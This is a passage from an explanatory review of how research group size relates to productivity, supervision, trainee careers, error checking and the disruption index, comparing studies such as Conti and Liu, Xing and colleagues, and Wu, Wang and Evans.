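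Under a coordination limit like the one in Kenna and Berche's model, the average contribution rises and then levels off, whereas under the Ringelmann effect it falls from the start. In the example above, strength per head rose from 12 to 14.5 and then to 14.75. Berche and colleagues make the same distinction, explaining that in their model it is the gain in quality from each additional person that declines.

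Making individual contributions visible should reduce loafing, but it would not help people who already have more colleagues than they can keep up with. In a laboratory where each student has a separate project and hopes to be first author of the resulting paper, a student who loafs mostly harms their own career. Loafing is therefore probably a minor cause of the decline in output per member in laboratories, and a more likely cause in a project that 30 people share.

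A Ringelmann pattern can occur without poor motivation. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups of language models also fell further short of their potential as they grew, and that models debating one another lost much more per member than people did in the experiments used for comparison.

Studies of open-source software disagree on whether output per member rises or falls as groups grow. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) reports that output often grew more than proportionally with the number of active contributors, but that periods of such growth were much rarer in projects with more than 33 people, possibly because larger groups are harder to coordinate. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) acknowledge that another team studying open-source work found the opposite, a Ringelmann effect, in which output per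 member falls as the group grows.

### Who produces what in a laboratory

Testing the junior-staff explanation requires knowing who was in each laboratory. *Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) uses complete staff lists for the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1966 to 2000. The lists cover 119 PIs and 5,694 laboratory members, and laboratories averaged about 14 members in a given year. The paper relates the number of members of each type to the laboratory's publications in that year and, separately, to its chance of a breakthrough paper, defined as one in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

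Larger laboratories published more, and postdocs accounted for most of the output. Graduate students contributed little to the number of papers, and technicians had no detectable effect on it. Breakthrough papers followed a different pattern:

| Staff | Number of papers | Breakthrough papers |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs with their own fellowships | Largest contribution | Clear contribution |
| Postdocs without fellowships | Large contribution | No detectable contribution |
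| Graduate students | Small contribution | About equal to postdocs with fellowships |
| Technicians | No detectable contribution | Clear contribution |

A PI who judged staff only by their papers would hire postdocs and dismiss technicians, and might lose some of the laboratory's best work. Part of the difference between postdocs with and without fellowships is probably due to ability rather than the fellowship itself, because committees award fellowships to promising people. Publication in three famous journals is also a rough measure of a breakthrough, and depends partly on editors' tastes.

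In the UK, Cook and colleagues also found no significant relationship between technicians and the number of papers. But groups with more PhD students published in journals with slightly lower impact factors on average, which seems to conflict with the students' role in breakthroughs at MIT. Both findings could be true if students write many ordinary papers and a few outstanding ones, or if MIT's students were unusual.

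Staff mix could explain the fall in output per head only if laboratories became more junior as they grew. At MIT, the number of postdocs rose over the 35 years while the numbers of students and technicians stayed roughly constant, so the department's laboratories grew mainly by adding the people who published most. In a department with less money for postdocs, laboratories might well grow by adding students instead. Cook and colleagues do not report whether the share of students rose with group size in their survey.

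### Italian universities

The decline is far from universal. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* covers about 39,500 scientists in 183 fields at 77 Italian universities from 2004 to 2008. For each field, it compares universities that have more staff in that field with those that have fewer. It measures productivity by citations per staff member, adjusted for subject and year and divided among co-authors.

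Italy suits such a comparison unusually well. The law set the same teaching load for everyone, pay did not depend on merit, and the government distributed most funding without competition, so large departments had less chance to attract better staff. Individuals still differed greatly, with 23% of the staff producing 77% of the total impact and 17% publishing nothing in the journals covered. The researchers therefore excluded 59 fields in which highly productive or inactive scientists were concentrated in large or small departments. Of the remaining 124 fields, 106 showed no significant link between size and productivity, which the researchers interpret as constant returns, 18 showed increasing returns, and none showed a significant decline.

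The test was crude, because it only checked whether departments above the median size were more often above the median productivity. In organic chemistry, 15 of the 24 larger departments had high productivity, compared with 9 of the 24 smaller ones, and even this difference was only just significant at the 10% level. The test could therefore have missed modest effects in many of the 106 fields without significant results. By chance alone, about 12 of the 124 fields would be significant at the 10% level, half in each direction. Instead, 18 were, all of them increases, which suggests that productivity tends to rise slightly with department size.

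Removing the 59 fields may have hidden more of this tendency. The authors defined top scientists by the same citations they used to measure productivity. If working in a larger department makes people more productive, it also turns more of them into top scientists, and the screening then removes the field as an example of selection. Before the screening, 41 fields had shown a significant link.

### Which explanations survive

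| Data | Evidence against | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| UK laboratory survey (Cook and colleagues) | A steep decline in what each new member adds | Dilution, a moderate communication cost, a more junior mix of staff, or errors in counting staff |
| UK assessment scores (Kenna and Berche) | A general fall in quality per head as departments grow | Selection of able staff into larger departments, or any cause of decline within one laboratory |
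| MIT staff lists (Conti and Liu) | Growth through junior staff, at least in this department over time | Dilution, communication costs, or a more junior mix elsewhere |
| Italian universities (*Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity*) | A large, general loss of output per scientist in bigger departments, and selection as the reason for not finding one | Dilution or communication costs within a laboratory, or modest effects of department size |

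Dilution of the PI's contribution is compatible with all four, because it predicts that output per member falls as laboratories grow but not as departments grow by adding PIs. Communication overhead can also fit all four if it arises mainly within laboratories, since two professors in the same department may hardly need to coordinate. Dilution doesn't need that assumption, so it is the simplest explanation of the UK survey, though it hasn't been established.

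Researchers could separate the explanations by using yearly staff lists like MIT's to follow each laboratory as it grew. If a twentieth member adds as many papers as a tenth member of the same rank and experience did, dilution is enough to explain the fall in output per member. If the twentieth adds fewer, the group is losing efficiency, either because its members spend more time on one another or because the PI has less time for each of them.

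## What large groups do to supervision

A PI with a larger laboratory has less time for each member, which could reduce what members produce, shorten their careers or let more mistakes into print. Supervision includes the time a member spends with the PI, the member's freedom to choose problems, and the checking of results, which can vary separately. For example, a PI with 30 students might see each of them twice a year, let them work on whatever they like and first look at their data in a draft paper. A human lead of AI instances also has to make choices about time, freedom and checking.

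### Time with the PI

A PI who sets aside ten hours a week for individual meetings can give each member of a group of ten an hour, but each member of a group of 30 only 20 minutes. Debray, Dewald-Wang and Ennis (2024), in *Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort*, asked 129 doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, how often they met their advisers. Students in both the largest and the smallest laboratories met their advisers less often than students in mid-sized ones.

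Laboratory size is an unreliable guide to how much attention a student gets. In large laboratories, PIs probably run short of time or leave supervision to postdocs. But students who were dissatisfied with their advisers came from smaller laboratories on average. Debray and colleagues suggest that PIs who put little effort into mentoring have trouble attracting and keeping students. When Prosee and Kale (2023) asked about this in *Mentoring practices predictive of doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort*, Debray added that some small laboratories belong to new PIs who are still learning to mentor, and others to PIs near retirement who were students long ago.

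In a survey of 129 students, a quarter of those invited, those who met their advisers more often better understood what their advisers expected, felt better prepared for academic research and were more likely to be on track to finish on time. They were not detectably more likely to have submitted a paper as first author. The survey therefore does not directly support the idea that output per member falls because the PI has less time for each person, but a sample this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

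Other people can partly replace the PI. Students who rarely met their advisers felt less prepared for academic careers, but not if other faculty gave them feedback on their research. The statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.078). Students with standing appointments or an adviser with an open door had more meetings than those who had to arrange each one.

### Careers after large and small groups

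The best-known study of group size and trainees' careers, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), compares what became of people who trained in big and small groups. It does not measure supervision directly. The 2022 preprint describes the method, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published a revised version with more data in 2025.

Xing and colleagues took records of who trained whom from the Academic Family Tree, a website that volunteers contribute to, and matched the scientists to their papers in a large publication database. They defined a trainee's group as everyone who finished training under the same mentor within five years before or after that trainee. Because this counts trainees over about a decade, a group of ten may never have had ten trainees at once. The measure also leaves out technicians.

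They then ranked the trainees who graduated in each year by the size of their groups, counting the top quarter as coming from big groups and the bottom quarter as coming from small ones. They counted a trainee as having "survived" in academia if he or she trained at least one person within 25 years of graduating. By this definition, a scientist who publishes for decades in a company laboratory but trains nobody counts as a dropout. Defining survival by trainees' publications ten years after graduation gave similar results.

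The published study covers 1.5 million scientists and 1.8 million mentorships in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*. Between the 1980s and 1995, survival in academia was 38–48% lower, in relative terms, among trainees from big groups than among those from small ones. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives an example of absolute rates from the preprint's smaller dataset. In physics in 1990, 61% of small-group trainees survived, compared with 33% of big-group trainees, a relative difference of 46%.

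Among the survivors, those from big groups wrote papers that attracted more citations, and they ranked more often among the most cited scientists. *A genealogical approach to academic success* found the same mixed result on a smaller scale. Ten more fellow trainees raised a person's odds of never training anyone by about 9%, but those who did train others trained about 9% more people.

### Why the comparison reverses

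Whether big or small groups do better depends on whether the average includes trainees who drop out. Suppose that 60 of every 100 small-group trainees stay and go on to train five people each, while 35 of every 100 big-group trainees stay and train seven each. Big-group trainees who stay train more people each, but the 100 who started in small groups train 300 people in total, compared with 245 for the 100 who started in big groups.

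Survivors from big groups could have better records simply because a smaller share of people survive there, even if the training is no better. If ability follows the same bell curve in both kinds of group and the most able survive, the top 35% who survive in big groups would average 1.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.64 for the top 60% in small groups.

Filtering cannot be the whole explanation in every field, however. In the preprint, chemists and physicists from big groups were more likely than those from small groups to train more than about five people, even counting dropouts. Removing more people could not by itself produce more high achievers for every 100 who started, so something else must have helped, such as better training, useful contacts or more ambitious recruits. In neuroscience, small groups were slightly ahead at every level, so filtering might be enough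 to explain the results.

### Is scarce attention the cause?

Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that fierce competition for the mentor's time may explain the lower survival in large groups. Xing and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In big groups, trainees who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out, but small groups showed no noticeable difference. Trainees whose mentors published more were also less likely to survive, as we would expect if those mentors were busier.

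But joint papers are a poor measure of attention. An able student produces more results for the mentor to help write up, and a mentor may spend more time with students who already look likely to succeed. In both cases, joint papers would correlate with survival even if attention did not affect it.

Competition for jobs is another possible cause. CORDIS's *How important is teamwork for academic success* describes research led by the University of Kansas that found worse academic career prospects in disciplines with larger teams. That could explain why survival is low in a whole field, but not why big-group trainees do worse than small-group trainees who graduate in the same field and year, since both apply for the same jobs. Competition explains that gap only if trainees of the same PI compete with each other more than with other applicants, perhaps because they all know the same methods.

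Selection could also produce the gap. A PI with ten places may accept students whom a PI with two would reject, or attract more students who plan to work in industry. Xing and colleagues compared trainees who had similar early publication records and whose mentors also had similar records. The abstract posted by NERDS, Sinatra's former research group, says the pattern also holds at institutions of different prestige. Neither check accounts for students' career plans. Matching on early publications may also hide part of any real effect, because good supervision helps students publish early.

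A more basic problem is that the volunteer records may omit trainees who dropped out, which would make groups look both smaller and more successful. Suppose that two mentors each train ten people, four of whom later run their own groups. If volunteers list all ten trainees for one mentor but only the four successful ones for the other, the first appears to have a group of ten with 40% survival and the second a group of four with 100% survival, although the mentors did equally well. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that records are missing. They used only the three best-covered fields and adjusted for mentors' productivity and citations, but these steps do little to correct for trainees missing from a single mentor's record.

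University dissertation records are less vulnerable, because they list graduates whatever they do next. Woo and Shibayama (2026), in *Reproduction of Scientists*, used them to study 17,010 US supervisors and 78,102 of their PhD students. They define an academic family as a supervisor and all of that person's students over a career. Their estimates imply that students from a family twice as large stop publishing at a rate about 7% higher. This suggests a much smaller penalty than the 38–48% in Xing and colleagues' study, although a difference in rates is not directly comparable with a difference in survival over 25 years, and the dissertation data leave out graduates who never published.

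By contrast, another of Woo and Shibayama's estimates suggests that students in larger families are more likely to become supervisors. When a family doubles in size, the number of students who later do so rises by a factor of about 2.6. This may be because supervisors with many students started earlier, which would give their students more years to find posts and take on students before the records end. Xing and colleagues avoid this problem by following everyone for 25 years. Large groups probably have somewhat higher dropout rates, but how much higher is uncertain, and nobody has separated the effect of the PI's attention from other causes.

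In Woo and Shibayama's data, students from a family twice as large published only about 2% fewer papers over careers of the same length. Their supervisors published about 51% more, close to the 48% that Cook and colleagues estimated for UK laboratories that double in size. If members' productivity hardly changes while the PI's papers rise by half, dilution of the PI's contribution is a more natural explanation than a collapse in training. The comparison is loose because the students' totals include everything they wrote after leaving.

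### Freedom to choose problems

Woo and Shibayama mainly study how far students move away from their supervisor's topics, which they call exploration. They used a language model to turn dissertations and the supervisor's papers into numerical vectors, measured the distance between them, and averaged it over all of a supervisor's students. They left out papers the supervisor had written with those students.

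Supervisors whose students explored one standard deviation more published about 21% fewer papers over their careers, regardless of family size. In families with two students, the same increase in exploration was associated with about 7% fewer papers per student and a 7% higher rate of students leaving research. Both differences shrank as families grew and disappeared at about nine students.

Exploration also widened the range of topics that large families covered, but narrowed it in families with fewer than about four students. The range was measured as the distance between a family's two least similar papers. Woo and Shibayama's explanation is that students in small families benefit from close supervision only while they work on topics similar to the supervisor's. Those who move to other topics tend to publish less and leave sooner, so they have less time to develop a new area. A large family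 can lose a few such students and still end up with a wider range.

Part of the advantage of large families comes from the measure, because they write more papers and a single unusual paper can extend the range. The pattern also fits both explanations of why students leave. Students may gain by moving away from a crowded topic, or lose little by moving away from a supervisor who had no time for them.

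Topic distance is an imperfect measure of freedom because it does not show who chose the topic. A PI can assign a student an unfamiliar topic, and a student can freely choose to continue the PI's work. Topic distance also does not show whether students keep their projects when they leave. *Exaptation* (2024) notes that some mentors do not let them, although these projects are often crucial to a junior scientist's success.

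Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013), in *Adaptating Organization in Science*, measured members' role in planning more directly. They surveyed the heads of 396 Japanese biology laboratories in 2010, 44% of those contacted. For each of six tasks, from choosing a subject to writing the paper, the heads said whether people of each rank played no part, a supporting part or a leading part. Most of the analysis covers 309 laboratories that had at least one junior researcher and one PhD student. These laboratories had 9.2 people on average. In about a third of laboratories, members played a leading part in planning.

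Laboratories whose members did more of the planning had more citations per staff member. One step up the planning scale went with about 52% more citations per staff member in basic research and 43% more in applied research, though the applied result was only marginally significant. Applied laboratories did not publish more papers when members did more of the planning, so the benefit was in how often others cited their work.

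Experience seems to matter. The benefit was statistically significant at highly ranked universities but not at others. In basic research, laboratories where PhD students shared the leading role with junior researchers did slightly worse than those where only junior researchers had it. Heads who involved members in planning also tended to monitor their students frequently, so freedom did not mean neglect.

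Shibayama and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run the other way. A head with excellent postdocs will let them plan more, and such postdocs also write papers that others cite.

### Checking results

A PI who works at the bench can notice a failed experiment within a day, but one who reads only monthly reports may not learn of it until a student has wasted weeks. Shibayama and colleagues found that a one-step increase on a scale of the head's bench work went with about 59% more citations per staff member in basic laboratories and about 32% fewer in applied ones. They argue that plans change constantly in basic research, so members need quick advice and the head needs to recognise unexpected results. In their view, applied projects more often follow a fixed plan, so the head's time is better spent elsewhere. The published version, *Organizational design of University laboratories*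 (2015), also concludes that overlapping roles suit basic research and separate roles suit applied research.

The benefit in basic research was larger in bigger laboratories, where heads presumably find it hardest to make time for experiments. One head told the researchers that PIs who had stopped doing experiments often misread results and gave foolish instructions, which members tended to follow without question if the PI was famous. Such a mistake would do more harm in a larger group. But the survey measured citations, not errors, so it cannot show that better checking produced the benefit.

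Retractions provide more direct evidence about errors, although they concern author teams rather than laboratories. *Pathogenic organization in science* (Walsh, Lee and Tang, 2019) compared 195 retracted papers with 349 similar unretracted papers. Retraction was more common among papers whose authors had divided the work more strictly, even after adjusting for team size. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Lee and Walsh describe the measure of this division as the share of tasks that only one team member performed.

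Lee and Walsh give several reasons why a strict division of labour might let errors through. If one person prepares the samples, another runs the test and a third analyses the numbers, the analyst may never hear about doubts over the samples. Each may also assume that someone else has checked the work, or hesitate to question a trusted colleague. The same conditions make dishonesty easier. An investigation of the accounting professor James Hunton found that he was the only source of the data in his studies and had given his co-authors only summaries.

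The study's design has limits. Journals retract only papers whose problems someone has found and reported, so the study cannot measure errors that nobody noticed. Because the researchers selected retracted papers and then looked for matches, the proportions in their sample don't show how often journals retract papers in general. Teams that divide work strictly may also differ in other ways, such as working under more pressure to publish.

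Still, the adjustment for team size suggests that a team of 20 can check its work well if at least two people do or closely follow each step, and that even a team of four can check badly if nobody understands anyone else's part. Lee and Walsh recommend independent checks, rotating tasks and training people in each other's work. They expect these measures to make research more reliable but possibly less productive, because two people doing the same step can't be working on different ones.

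## The disruption index and the 2019 finding on small teams

Researchers use the disruption index (D) to distinguish, across millions of papers, results that change what other people study from results that refine what they already know. Counts of papers or citations don't make this distinction. Researchers calculate D from how later papers cite a work and its sources. Its best-known use is the 2019 study of small and large author teams.

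### How the index works

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, devised the index for patents. Some inventions make older technology obsolete and others make it more useful, but both may attract many citations. Funk and Owen-Smith reasoned that if an invention replaces its predecessors, later inventors will cite it alone, and if it builds on them, later inventors will cite it together with them. For papers, the formula is

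D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper under study (the focal paper) but none of its references. B is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 120, D is 40/200, or 0.20. Changing one number at a time gives other scores:

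| F | B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,920 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 60 | 120 | −0.20 |

The sign of D depends only on whether F is larger than B, but a large R brings the score close to zero. This makes sense for a paper with a positive score, because a large R means that many people worked in the area without citing it. For a paper with a negative score, the effect is perverse. In the last two rows, R increases by 120 and the score rises from −0.50 to −0.20, as if the paper had become more disruptive. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, consider this inconsistency a significant threat to the validity of the scores.

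R is usually large. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* that the most cited reference in a paper's list receives, on average, about 40% of the citations to the whole list. Among papers with at least ten citations, the most cited reference typically had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. Nearly all scores are therefore close to zero. The median is about −0.0001, and even Nobel Prize-winning papers average only 0.1. Lin, Li and Wu conclude that D mainly measures whether a paper has displaced its most cited reference.

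James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA almost completely replaced its own references in later citations. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) give it a D of 0.96, which is in the top 1%. A score that high means that, of the later papers citing the DNA paper or any of its references, at least 96% cite the DNA paper and none of its references. Its most cited reference was a rival model by Pauling and Corey with three strands instead of two. That model was wrong, so later biologists had little reason to cite it.

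The 2001 paper on the human genome has a D of −0.017, which means that papers citing it together with its sources outnumber those citing it alone by 17 for every 1,000 papers in F, B and R combined. That difference is small, but most scores are so close to zero that it puts the paper in the bottom 6%.

### What citations can and cannot reveal

D rests on the assumption that a paper draws on the works it cites. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, call this a strong assumption, because researchers also cite papers to persuade readers, to criticise, or as a formality. If someone who relied only on the focal paper also cites one of its references as a formality, that one citation moves their paper from F to B. People may also stop citing an older work because it is so familiar that nobody bothers to credit it, rather than because it is obsolete.

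In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue that D detects changes in whom people cite, which can have many causes. They re-examined data from a study in *Science* on disruption and scientists' career age. In 2010, 57.5% of articles from Iraq and 56% of those from Nigeria had a positive D, compared with 26.9% of those from China. This gap probably doesn't mean that Iraq was twice as good as China at overturning established ideas. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may be replacing internationally known references with local ones.

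Gaps in databases can also raise scores. If a paper cites only books and the database does not cover them, B and R are both zero and D is 1. In a Chinese social science database that leaves out citations to most English-language work, 27.5% of papers had a D of exactly 1, according to Leibel and Bornmann's 2023 review. The share was 3.1% for management papers in a large international database and below 2% in four other fields.

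The best evidence for D comes from experts' opinions of well-known papers. For the 2019 study of team size, 20 scholars named papers that had disrupted or developed their fields. The disruptive papers had an average D of 0.21 and the developmental ones −0.011. Lin, Li and Wu report that a randomly chosen disruptive paper would have a higher D than a randomly chosen developmental one 83% of the time. But the scholars had seen examples of each kind and presumably chose clear cases, so their agreement with D is weaker evidence about ordinary papers, whose scores may differ by only a few thousandths.

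D also does not directly reflect whether a paper is correct. Critics who cite a paper to refute a false claim in it add to its F if they cite none of its references. D does not measure importance either. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper can score 0.33 from just three later papers, if two cite it without citing any of its references and the third cites both it and one of its references.

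Important papers can have strongly negative scores. In 1995, physicists turned sodium into a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas whose atoms share one quantum state. Others had just made one from rubidium, but the sodium condensate was more than a hundred times larger, and the work contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2001. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, calculated a D of −0.55 for the sodium paper. They also found negative scores for 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers, and consider development no less important than disruption.

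Work that never appears as a paper has no disruption score. A laboratory might spend two years showing that a popular method fails, or teach a new technique to a dozen visitors, but neither would affect anyone's D without a paper.

### The fall in disruption as teams grow

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) was the first study to apply D to scientific papers. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, but Wu and colleagues could not calculate D for all of them. According to Leibel and Bornmann, they did so for more than 24 million papers. An early version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), describes a network of 1.3 million patents and 26,900 software projects.

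The patent network is small because US records began to separate applicants' citations from those of patent examiners only in 2001. Wu and colleagues used only applicants' citations in their main analysis. For patents from 2009, D fell with team size when they used these citations but rose when they used examiners' citations instead. They argue that examiners cite competing technology, whereas applicants cite what they built on. That argument is reasonable, but it means the finding for patents depends on why people cite.

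One software project "cites" another if a core member copied the second project's code while working on the first. 69% of projects had the maximum D score of 1, so the index could do little to tell projects apart. The evidence from papers is by far the strongest.

According to AcaWiki's summary of the published study, as teams grew from one member to 50, papers fell by 70 percentiles in the ranking by D, patents by 30 and software by 50. A fall of 70 percentiles would move a paper from ranking above 90% of the others to ranking above 20%. The early version of the study gives the same numbers as percentages, which a reader could mistake for a 70% fall in D itself.

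The fall in D as teams grow is tiny in raw units. Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to data on 88,863 scientists with Google Scholar profiles, who had written about two million papers. D was 0.00027 lower for each additional author. At that rate, D is about 0.0024 lower for a paper with ten authors than for a paper with one, and about 0.013 lower for a paper with 50, on a scale from −1 to +1. If 1,000 later papers cite a given paper, its references or both, and one that cited only the paper had also cited one of its references, D would be 0.002 lower. That is most of the difference between one author and ten.

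Both descriptions of the fall are accurate. It looks large in percentiles and negligible in raw units because so many papers have scores close to zero that a tiny change in D moves a paper past millions of others. Leibel and Bornmann doubt that the effect matters in practice. But an average can hide differences among the most disruptive papers, which are probably the ones a funder cares about most. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were about 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive one.

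Much of the fall in disruption appears between one and ten authors, as the sociologist John Walsh pointed out to The Conversation. About 98% of the non-review papers had ten authors or fewer, so the finding provides much more evidence about the difference between, say, two authors and eight than about the difference between 50 and 500.

### Comparisons within fields and within authors

Wu and colleagues examined 10,907 journals separately to allow for differences between fields, and found that D fell as teams grew in 86% of them. The pattern also held across decades and even among review articles, which summarise earlier work. The decline was steepest among the most cited papers.

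The only consistent exceptions were in engineering and computing. Researchers in these fields often publish at conferences, but the database covered only journals. Much AI research also appears at conferences, so the study is a poor guide to the effect of team size in AI.

Wu and colleagues also calculated three other versions of D, including one that leaves out R, and all three fell as teams grew. So the perverse effect of R on negative scores cannot explain the whole pattern. Another feature of the index might explain it. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) attribute the pattern to the longer reference lists of large teams.

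Wu and colleagues used author fixed effects to compare papers by the same scientist. Each additional author was associated with a decrease in D of 0.00018, two thirds of the original 0.00027. The remaining third presumably reflects differences between scientists who usually work in small teams and those who usually work in large ones.

Wu and colleagues then tried to account for topic as well. They used a simple neural network to turn each paper's title and abstract into 100 numbers, which were similar for papers on similar subjects, and added these numbers to the comparison. The estimate within authors hardly changed, from 0.00018 to 0.00017. In the published version, they conclude that topic and research design explain only a small part of the effect.

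This rules out crude explanations, such as large teams working mostly in medicine and small ones in mathematics. But scientists may still choose team size to suit the task. The network would probably treat two papers on the same chemical reaction as similar, even if one reported its discovery and the other adapted it for industry. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls may miss such detailed differences between projects.

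### Where teams look for ideas

Wu and colleagues also measured the average age of each paper's references and how often those references had been cited. Single authors and small teams cited older and less popular papers, while large teams cited recent work that was already well known.

The difference in age is modest. For papers from 2010, the curve that Wu and colleagues fitted implies that a ten-author paper's references were about 15% younger on average than a single-author paper's. The difference in popularity is larger. Among five-year-old references, the corresponding curve implies that those in a ten-author paper had more than twice as many citations as those in a single-author paper.

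A large team probably knows at least as much of the older literature as one person does. Wu and colleagues argue that it also has at least as much access to obscure work but chooses to build on it less often. According to the University of Chicago, they see this difference in how teams search the literature as the main reason large teams are less disruptive.

However, a paper's D depends partly on how popular its references are. If a paper cites a famous predecessor, many later papers will cite that predecessor too, which increases B and R. Leibel and Bornmann describe a case in which removing one highly cited reference raised a paper's D from −0.541 to −0.176, though the paper's content was unchanged. Large teams' preference for popular references would therefore lower their scores even if their ideas were just as original, and the findings on search and disruption would partly be the same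 finding.

Small teams' work was recognized later. Wu and colleagues used an index of delayed attention, which is high when a paper goes unnoticed for years and then attracts a burst of citations. Papers by one or two authors scored four times as high on average as papers by ten. Disruptive papers also tended to receive fewer citations than others in their first decade but more in the long run. A committee that judges research after three years will therefore tend to undervalue disruptive papers. The length of the citation window also affects comparisons of D.

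Wu and colleagues also measured how often a paper cited unusual combinations of journals, a common measure of novelty. Novelty by this measure rose with team size up to about eight authors and then fell sharply. By 20 authors, it was a third as high as for single authors. A team of eight may therefore be better than one person at combining distant subjects, even though later papers more often cite the team's work together with its sources.

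### Explanations and advice to funders

Wu and colleagues offer several explanations for the pattern. One is that a large team needs a steady supply of money and results to pay its members, and a failure can damage many reputations at once, so it may prefer a problem that everyone already considers important. Lingfei Wu's account of the project, *Small Teams Disrupt*, adds that large teams may interfere with individual members' insights. James Evans similarly told The Conversation that a large group has to find common ground, which is usually "yesterday's hits".

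Evans's example is the detection of gravitational waves, ripples in space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. The paper had more than 1,000 authors and led to a Nobel Prize, but it tested a prediction that Albert Einstein had made alone a century earlier. The task had to be done by a large team because of the detectors it required, and its result was bound to be developmental however well the members shared ideas.

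Citation records do not show how a team chose its problem or whether it rejected a strange idea, so they cannot test most of these explanations directly. In the early version, however, Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from several large government agencies. If large teams develop existing ideas because coordination is difficult, small teams should keep their advantage whoever pays for the work, since a grant does not make three people harder to coordinate. The result fits better with an explanation based on risk and accountability. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write safe proposals in anticipation, or that a team may feel bound to a plan once an agency has paid for it.

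Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested to The Conversation that team size may depend on how far an idea has developed. A strange idea starts with one or two people and attracts enough money and colleagues for a large project only if it survives their first tests. Small teams would then be more disruptive because they work on newer ideas, not because they are small. Wu and colleagues' finding that large teams often build on earlier successes of small ones fits this account.

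They advise supporting teams of many sizes. Evans told the University of Chicago that funders should act more like venture capitalists than like a large bank, funding many small, mostly unconnected projects and expecting most to fail. Wu and colleagues also warn that giving grants to selected small teams may not be enough, because the funded ones differed little from large teams. Changing team size while keeping the same cautious reviewers and fixed plans might achieve very little. If Galesic is right, splitting up large teams could even do harm by taking people away from ideas that are ready for development without producing any new ones.

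## The dispute over whether small teams are more disruptive

Both sides of the debate find in the raw data that papers by large teams have lower disruption scores on average than papers by small ones, but they disagree about why. Critics of the 2019 study argue that large teams cite more references, and that a long reference list lowers the score whatever the paper contains. Some of them conclude that large teams are more disruptive. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, replied with other colleagues in 2025 and again in October 2026.

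### How a longer reference list changes D

In the earlier example, 60 later papers cite only the focal paper (F), 20 cite it together with at least one of its references (B) and 120 cite only the references (R), which gives a D of 0.20. Suppose the focal paper had reported the same work but listed more references. Some of the papers counted in F would also cite one of the added references, so they would move to B. Papers that cite the added references but not the focal paper would raise R. If 20 papers move from F to B and R rises from 120 to 320, D falls from 0.20 to 0.

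| What changes | F | B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.20 |
| R rises by 200 | 60 | 20 | 320 | 0.10 |
| 20 papers move from F to B | 40 | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| 20 papers move and R rises by 200 | 40 | 40 | 320 | 0 |
| 30 papers move from F to B | 30 | 50 | 120 | −0.10 |
| 30 papers move and R rises by 200 | 30 | 50 | 320 | −0.05 |

The move from F to B alone brings D to zero here, because D is zero whenever F equals B. A larger R only moves a score closer to zero, as in the last two rows. A longer list can therefore raise the D of a developmental paper, which is negative, if it adds a lot to R and moves few papers from F to B. We cannot work out from the arithmetic alone whether long lists lower D on average.

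### Citation inflation

Reference lists have grown for decades. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Longer reference lists and the growing number of papers together add about 5% a year to the number of citations the literature produces, which is known as citation inflation. A later paper can cite the focal paper only once, but it can cite any number of other works, so R grows faster than F and B. Petersen and colleagues derive that the ratio of R to F + B grows in proportion to the length of the average reference list.

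Teams grew over the same decades, so a comparison across decades could show D falling with team size even if size had no effect. Wu and colleagues adjusted for publication year in 2019, which removes much of this problem, but not for differences in reference list length between papers from the same year.

To isolate the effect of longer reference lists, Petersen and colleagues simulated citation networks in which every paper from the same year had the same number of references. The simulation did not model originality, yet the disruption index, D, fell steadily as the lists grew. When they stopped the lists from growing, D began to rise.

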